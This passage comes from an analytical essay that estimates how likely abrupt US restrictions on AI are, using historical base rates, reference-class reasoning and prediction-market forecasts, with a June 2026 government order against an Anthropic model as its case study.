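The 95% ranges treat every technology-year as independent evidence, but many of the cases are related. Five of the 15 technologies come from biology, and all five were, at least arguably, abruptly restricted somewhere. Several of them involved the same funders, regulators and ethics committees, and officials drew on earlier cases. If the 15 technologies provide only as much information as seven or eight unrelated ones, the ranges should be roughly 40% wider.

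Countries don't act independently either, so an American rate can't be turned into a worldwide one by giving each of nearly 200 governments its own 0.7% chance of acting each year. That would imply about a 74% chance each year that at least one government restricts a given technology, but the sample contains only three technologies with a clear case anywhere in 376 years. Some restrictions by smaller governments are surely missing from the sample, but not enough to explain the difference. Most governments have little of the technology to restrict, and many wait to see what the larger ones do.

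### Choosing the reference class

For almost any forecast, one could reasonably use any of several groups of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of an editor predicting the sales of a book, who could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. The largest group gives the best statistics but may include books that have little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be only two, and the new book could sell far more or far less than either.

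Sometimes the choice hardly matters. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, calculated what an uninformed observer might have said:

- 4% of the world's countries had nuclear weapons;
- 13% had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
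- 17% of Middle Eastern countries did.

Each of these was so far below near-certainty that it should have made the analysts pause, whichever one they preferred. (Iraq had in fact used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so a good forecast would have started higher than 17%.)

The choice matters more in construction. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, found that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The planner of a railway tunnel would have to decide whether to use the average for railways or the one for bridges and tunnels. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) sorts 11,011 projects into 23 types and finds that overruns are substantially smaller for "modular natives", its name for types of project built from repeated units.

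For restrictions on AI, the choice can decide the answer:

| Reference class, US restrictions only | Restrictions | Technology-years | Chance in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, social media and cryptocurrency | 0 | 67 | 0.7% |
| Whole sample without AI, clear cases | 1 | 373 | 0.4% |
| The five biological technologies, including arguable cases | 4 | 137 | 3.2% |
| AI since ChatGPT | 1 | 4 | 31% |

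Someone who sees AI as software will choose the first class, while someone who sees it as a dangerous research programme in a few specialised laboratories will lean towards biology. Both can argue for their choice, and it affects the forecast more than the counting that follows. Flyvbjerg advises choosing a class "broad enough to be statistically meaningful but narrow enough to be truly comparable", but with so few cases, no class here is clearly both.

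A forecaster who cannot decide between the classes can average their figures, giving more weight to the classes that seem closer to the case at hand. With equal weights, the four figures average about 9%, but nearly all of that comes from the last row, which is based on a single event. Reporting the figures separately at least shows readers where they differ.

### Do base rates improve forecasts?

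The case for using base rates began with evidence that people neglect them. In *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4*, Kahneman and Tversky found that people, even those with statistical training, predict whatever outcome best resembles their impression of a case, with little regard for how common that outcome is. In *Intuitive Prediction*, they called this neglect "perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction" and proposed that forecasters begin by choosing a reference class. They added that nobody had yet systematically tested their procedure.

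Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of seeing this error first-hand in a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members privately estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. They carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known this history all along but hadn't thought to use it until somebody asked.

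Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a method for budgeting transport projects, which the British government adopted in 2004. He had a professional interest in the method's success, but Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it independently. They compared it with the most common traditional methods, using data from real projects, and found that it gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

Political forecasts are closer to the present problem. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran a team in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored, with questions such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date. Chang and colleagues report that the team randomly assigned some forecasters to less than an hour of training in base rates and several other principles. The training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in each of four years. This is good evidence for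 the training as a whole, but it does not show how much base rates contributed.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had a better average score than those citing any other principle, 0.17 on a scale where lower is better, against 0.49 for untrained forecasters. But the forecasters chose when to tick the box, and those who think of comparison classes may simply be better forecasters.

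Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a program to detect comparison classes in what forecasters wrote, rather than relying on the boxes. Forecasters had to predict, for example, whether North Korea would launch a missile of at least medium range in the summer of 2019. One speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. People who more often wrote the second kind of explanation were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 in one set of tournament data and 0.32 in another. These correlations are modest, equivalent to about 3% and 10% of the variation in accuracy, and they don't prove that the habit caused the greater accuracy.

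Tetlock and colleagues recall that experts in his earlier study of political judgement had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when they predicted changes of leader, economic indicators and changes of policy. An abrupt restriction is a change of policy, so an expert's confident prediction of what the government will do next deserves some suspicion.

But most of these successes involved outcomes with a long and reliable record, such as the cost of roads. Flyvbjerg concedes that a reference class is harder to choose for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may fail to predict outcomes with no precedent. A government halt to AI training would be unprecedented.

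Kahneman and Tversky's procedure combines the class average with an expert's intuitive estimate. The expert judges how well such estimates have predicted past results, and the worse they have done, the further the expert moves the estimate towards the average. An editor who thinks a manuscript is better than 95% of similar novels should predict sales in the top 5% only if such impressions predict sales perfectly. If they don't predict sales at all, the editor should forecast average sales for every book.

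## Adjusting the rate for AI, and what forecasters have predicted

On a strict count, the historical rate of abrupt US restrictions is 0.7% a year per technology. A forecaster who starts from that rate has to decide how much AI differs from nuclear power, cloning and the other technologies in the sample. Few of the differences affect every kind of restriction in the same way. Competition with China, for example, makes the US government less likely to halt training but more likely to bar foreigners from a model.

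### Why governments might hold back

American companies lead China's in AI by less than a year. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the gap at seven months, and in April 2026 Kyle Chan told a House committee that China's best models trailed by "several months or more". If the US government stopped American companies from training models for a year, they would risk losing that lead. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated its call for a worldwide pause, but the Trump administration finds the idea unacceptable, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

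A treaty could bind the US and China, but they are far from agreeing on one. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends talks in which each side would explain how it assesses and handles particular risks, without negotiating. Meanwhile, rivalry has encouraged export restrictions, including the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

AI also makes money at every stage of its development, because companies sell each model while they build the next. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay that introduced his survey, Maas observes that states found it easier to abandon projects that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. A half-built nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, could not be sold.

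So far, profit has mostly weakened controls on hardware. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. Trump followed much the same reasoning in December 2025 when he decided to allow sales of the H200 chip.

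*Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how the US government might take control of AI, counts more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike any industry a government has nationalised. Yet money on this scale did not protect Anthropic. According to FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026), the company had just filed confidentially for a stock market listing of roughly $965 billion when the government forced its best public model offline. The money at stake may help explain why the order lasted only 18 days. A long halt to training or data centre construction would threaten much more of the investment in AI.

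Anyone can download and run *open-weight models*, so officials have less reason to block a model if foreigners can get an open-weight one that is nearly as good. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. OpenRouter lets customers switch easily between models, so its users are probably keener on cheap alternatives than most people. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) uses an economic model to argue that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so the number of people who want it and can afford it keeps growing.

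Finally, AI has no obvious substitute. Governments could phase out CFCs because chemists were developing other refrigerants, but nothing else does everything people expect from advanced AI. This mainly makes it harder to restrict AI in general, because any single model has plenty of substitutes. Customers who lost Fable could use one of Anthropic's older models or a competitor's.

### Why they might act anyway

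A government that wants to restrict frontier AI has few companies to deal with. In September 2025, a group of 52 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, expected there to be five or six frontier laboratories at the end of that year. Having so few companies makes orders on access and release easier to issue, and would make a halt to training easier to supervise.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, attributes 96% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025 to American firms, and 67% to Nvidia alone. The US government therefore has unusual power over who can train a large model, even in countries where it has no authority over the developers.

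The US government has also begun to use its legal powers. Chatham House observes that Washington is regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it would not. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the government's testing framework, because officials can threaten companies with immediate export controls. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the June order may be the first of several. However, lobbyists reportedly got the testing period in Trump's executive order cut from 90 days to 30. So far, officials have applied these powers to access and release but have not tried to use them against training.

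Public worry is harder to connect to any particular restriction. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour member of the House of Lords, writes that in late 2025 a coalition including Nobel laureates, policymakers and religious leaders demanded a ban on developing superintelligence. Hunt wants Britain to lead the effort. However, public protest has so far stopped data centres but not models, perhaps because people can object to a building at a council meeting.

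Some of the strongest warnings come from AI developers. Hunt quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that powerful AI could "in the worst case" destroy all life on earth. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged policymakers in Washington and Beijing to pay attention to a letter about AI's risks signed by people who build frontier models.

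In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments almost two years before the NIH issued its full guidelines, but AI developers have been less willing to act before the government does. In the same month as the laboratory count, Metaculus users saw a 4% chance that three or more frontier laboratories would jointly promise to limit their models' capabilities before 2026. Anthropic has called for a global pause, but it also argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. The company could sincerely hold both positions, since it may want everyone to stop but still want to win if nobody does. Together, the positions suggest that the warnings raise the chance of a treaty, or of controls on China, more than the chance that the US halts training alone.

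### Is a halt possible?

Maas thinks the historical record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doubts that AI will be one of the easier cases. Past restraint often depended on a lack of early profits, one institution owning the work, or public dislike of the technology, and he considers these features absent or weaker for AI. Since he wrote this in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, AI has become far more profitable, which strengthens his argument, but public calls for a ban have also become much louder.

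Heninger is more hopeful in an AI Impacts essay on muddling along. From 1978 until 2023, the United States completed hardly any newly started nuclear plants, because regulators added safety rules until new plants were uneconomical. The rest of the economy kept growing. Someone told in 1978 that so few plants would be completed might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Heninger offers this example partly in reply to critics such as Nora Belrose, who fears that only a world government could enforce a lasting ban on AI, and that such a government might become a permanent tyranny.

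Heninger also doubts that research would move abroad. Most of the innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it seldom reappears in another country. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, but by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. He accepts that researchers can work on AI remotely and send finished software anywhere, but argues that governments can regulate the hardware and prosecute people wherever they live.

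Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide halt, also think societies are good at slowing technology down. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the book's website, points out that the United States regulates drugs, housing and nuclear power, and that every state makes hairdressers pass an exam. Yudkowsky and Soares consider much of this regulation harmful. They argue that a ban on more advanced AI could be narrow, since people could keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars, and few people own large numbers of advanced chips. Letting the public keep the models it already uses is also an answer to the lack of a substitute for AI.

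*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out such a treaty, which would delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

These precedents are good evidence that governments can restrain an industry, but they provide little evidence about abrupt restrictions. American nuclear regulation tightened over many years, and hairdressing exams have not stopped innovation in hairdressing. Hunt's precedents, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, are treaties, which usually take years to negotiate. A forecaster who accepts this should raise their estimate of the chance that governments will eventually restrain AI, but hardly change their estimate of the chance that governments will do so within a year of a trigger.

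Sceptics argue that a halt would be harmful, unenforceable or both. Reason's *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, a response to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, argues that a moratorium would delay large benefits and probably do little for safety. It adds that China would be unlikely to join, and that it would be better for American and European laboratories to develop powerful AI than for those under authoritarian governments to do so. It also lists confident predictions that failed, such as mass famine in the 1970s, to show how badly people foresee disasters.

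Chatham House doubts that tighter restrictions on models or chips can fully prevent their spread, and notes that blocking a model just before release does not slow the research behind it. The Lawfare article argues that three years of chip controls failed to open a lasting gap with China and may have helped to close it, but the CFR article gives the same controls some of the credit for America's seven-month lead. Without the controls, the gap might have narrowed even more, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

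Heninger and Sytsma disagree partly because they consider different restrictions. Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread, while Sytsma's model begins after somebody has demonstrated the capability. Both can be right, but they would disagree about a long halt if algorithms kept improving on smaller computers. Heninger expects that progress to slow dramatically as money and talent leave the field. We can't settle this from the historical cases, because few restricted technologies had an ingredient that people could improve so cheaply.

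As with recreational drugs, the sceptics' arguments are more relevant to whether a restriction would work than to whether a government would impose one. The exception is China's likely refusal, which directly lowers the chance of a treaty.

### What forecasters predicted

In June 2025, 18 people on Metaculus estimated a 10% chance that the United States government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 (*Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). The published range was 8–15%, which presumably covers about the middle half of their estimates. The question had only just opened, so these were early estimates from a small group.

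Forecasters have considered limits on computing power for longer. Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022) stood at 41.9% in December 2024, with a range of 22–60%, and at 39.9% in early June 2026. A version with an earlier deadline, Metaculus' *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, covered limits imposed before 2026 on how much computing capacity a person or company may have, and it resolved No.

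Forecasters also think agreements with China are unlikely. Days before the June 2026 order, 144 people on Metaculus put the chance of a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is broader, since a treaty that only monitors AI development would count. In July 2025 its forecasters gave 19% for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 40% for 2040. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* was at 23% in March 2026 for a moratorium by the end of 2033, but only nine people had traded.

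The forecasting question closest to the June 2026 order was Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023). An *API* is a connection that lets other companies' software use a model. In October 2025, 93 forecasters gave a 1.9% chance that the US would restrict foreign access to some generative AI APIs before 2026. The deadline passed without a restriction, and the order came less than six months later.

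Milder measures seemed more likely. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). In late July 2026, the 820 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gave a 21% chance. One new safety requirement on any private AI developer, such as mandatory incident reporting, would be enough to resolve that question as Yes.

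### How the RAND question ended

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) opened on 4 November 2025. The question was whether controls "explicitly targeting frontier AI model development" would take effect by 31 July 2026. To count, the controls had to be legally binding, apply broadly and "not be limited to a single country or entity". They could cover model weights, computing resources for training frontier models, or cloud access for such training. In mid-December 2025 the crowd put the chance at 14%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*.

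RAND has since closed the programme. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative covers 298 scored questions out of 409 published, and this one appears to have no public resolution. The answer should be No under the question's criteria, because the June order, though binding and concerned with a frontier model, went to a single company, and the broad rule on renting chips to Chinese companies came in November, more than three months after the deadline.

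RAND's previous question, which did resolve, was whether new controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights would take effect between May and December 2025, again excluding controls on one country or company. The crowd gave about 55% on 9 May, shortly before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, but the Trump administration dropped that rule. The forecast fell to 10% by December, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) gives a final figure of 5%. No qualifying control took effect.

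Requiring a control to apply broadly is reasonable for forecasting policy, but it excludes the "is informed" letter, the fastest tool the government has used against AI companies. RAND's 14% therefore leaves out the kind of order that was issued, so it can't be treated as the chance of an abrupt restriction.

### Forecasts as yearly rates

These forecasts cover periods from a few weeks to 24 years, so their figures are hard to compare directly. If the risk is constant, a chance p over t years equals a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t). The 10% forecast for a veto covered about two and a half years, so the yearly chance is 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4%.

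On 17 June 2026, five days after Anthropic's models went offline, Manifold's *Will more US AI models be subject to US export control directives* (2026) stood at 52%. A Yes requires a new binding restriction on a different American model by the end of the year, but the restriction can be partial or aimed at one country.

| Event | Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Chance per year | By early December 2026 |
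|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing capacity before 2050 | 39.9%, Metaculus | June 2026 | 106 | 2% | Open |
| International moratorium by the end of 2033 | 23%, Manifold | March 2026 | 9 | 3% | Open |
| US–China limit on frontier AI before 2029 | 9%, Metaculus | June 2026 | 144 | 4% | Open |
| Formal US veto over frontier AI before 2028 | 10%, Metaculus | June 2025 | 18 | 4% | Open |
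| US limits on foreign API access before 2026 | 1.9%, Metaculus | October 2025 | 93 | 9% | Did not happen in time |
| US safety checks mandated before 20 January 2029 | 35%, Metaculus | August 2025 | – | 12% | Open |
| Broad US export controls on frontier AI by 31 July 2026 | 14%, RAND Forecasting Initiative | December 2025 | – | 22% | No, by its criteria |
| New US safety requirement in 2026 | 21%, Metaculus | July 2026 | 820 | 42% | Open |
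| Binding US order on another model in 2026 | 52%, Manifold | June 2026 | 23 | 74% | None publicly known |

Even the lowest of these rates is about three times the strict historical average for a US restriction, so forecasters evidently think AI is more likely to be restricted than the average technology in the sample. They consider the restrictions that would slow AI most, such as limits on computing power or an agreement with China, the least likely. The conversion to annual rates is least reliable for the shortest periods. Forecasters who gave 1.9% for the last weeks of 2025 did not necessarily think the chance for a whole year was 9%.

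### What the June order does to these estimates

Forecasters who gave a restriction a low probability of arriving before a deadline were usually right, but two of those restrictions arrived later. The limit on foreign access came less than six months after its question closed. In *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), forecasters gave a 1% chance that the government would restrict Chinese developers' access to American cloud computing before 2025. The question resolved No, and the government restricted chips for much of that business in November 2026, nearly two years after the deadline.

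The order is some evidence that the earlier rates were too low. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of such an order at 2% a year and another at 20%. The second gave it ten times the probability, so the order should move people noticeably towards that estimate. It should not move them all the way, because people looked for a matching question after the event, and forecasters also gave low odds to many other restrictions that still have not happened.

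The order probably doesn't settle the veto question because of how the question is worded. Officials deny that AI companies need permission to release a model, and the testing framework is voluntary, so the government has no *formal* veto. But it has shown that it can take a model off the market three days after release. The 10% forecast could turn out to be accurate about the law but still understate the risk that companies should have expected.

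An older forecasting exercise came closer to what happened. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter calling for a pause, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days. Each question drew only five or six answers on average, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative. According to Metaculus's summary, the group thought meaningful US policy action on AI was unlikely before 2027, but more likely if an incident occurred first. Participants were most optimistic about reducing risk through API restrictions and export controls on models, which the order of June 2026 combined.

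However, they had imagined a much worse trigger for a lasting pause. In their scenario, terrorists use an AI system in 2026 to blackmail politicians around the world, several of whom kill themselves. Governments then agree to ban training runs above a certain size. The actual trigger was a report of a jailbreak that had apparently harmed nobody, and it led to a much smaller restriction.

Forecasters may also have misjudged how soon an event would prompt a restriction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many expected too little progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some thought laboratories would hesitate to publish high scores for fear of scrutiny. A forecaster who underestimated how quickly models would learn to hack would also have underestimated the chance that hacking would prompt a government order.

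After the order, some people may have overcorrected. The 52% on Manifold covered little more than six months, while AI's record since ChatGPT implies about 20% for the same period. One trader argued for 70% because the government needed to act only once in 195 days and had just shown it was willing. Instead, OpenAI limited its next model at the government's request, which does not count because the request was not binding. A voluntary arrangement can make a binding restriction less likely while causing a similar delay.

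Forecasting how the restriction would end was easier than forecasting that it would happen. On 23 June, while Fable was still offline, FutureSearch's median date for its return to American users was 9 July. Fable came back on 1 July. FutureSearch also correctly expected a negotiated compromise and continued limits on Mythos. Its clear mistake was predicting that foreigners would probably not regain access in 2026. They got Fable back on the same day as Americans.
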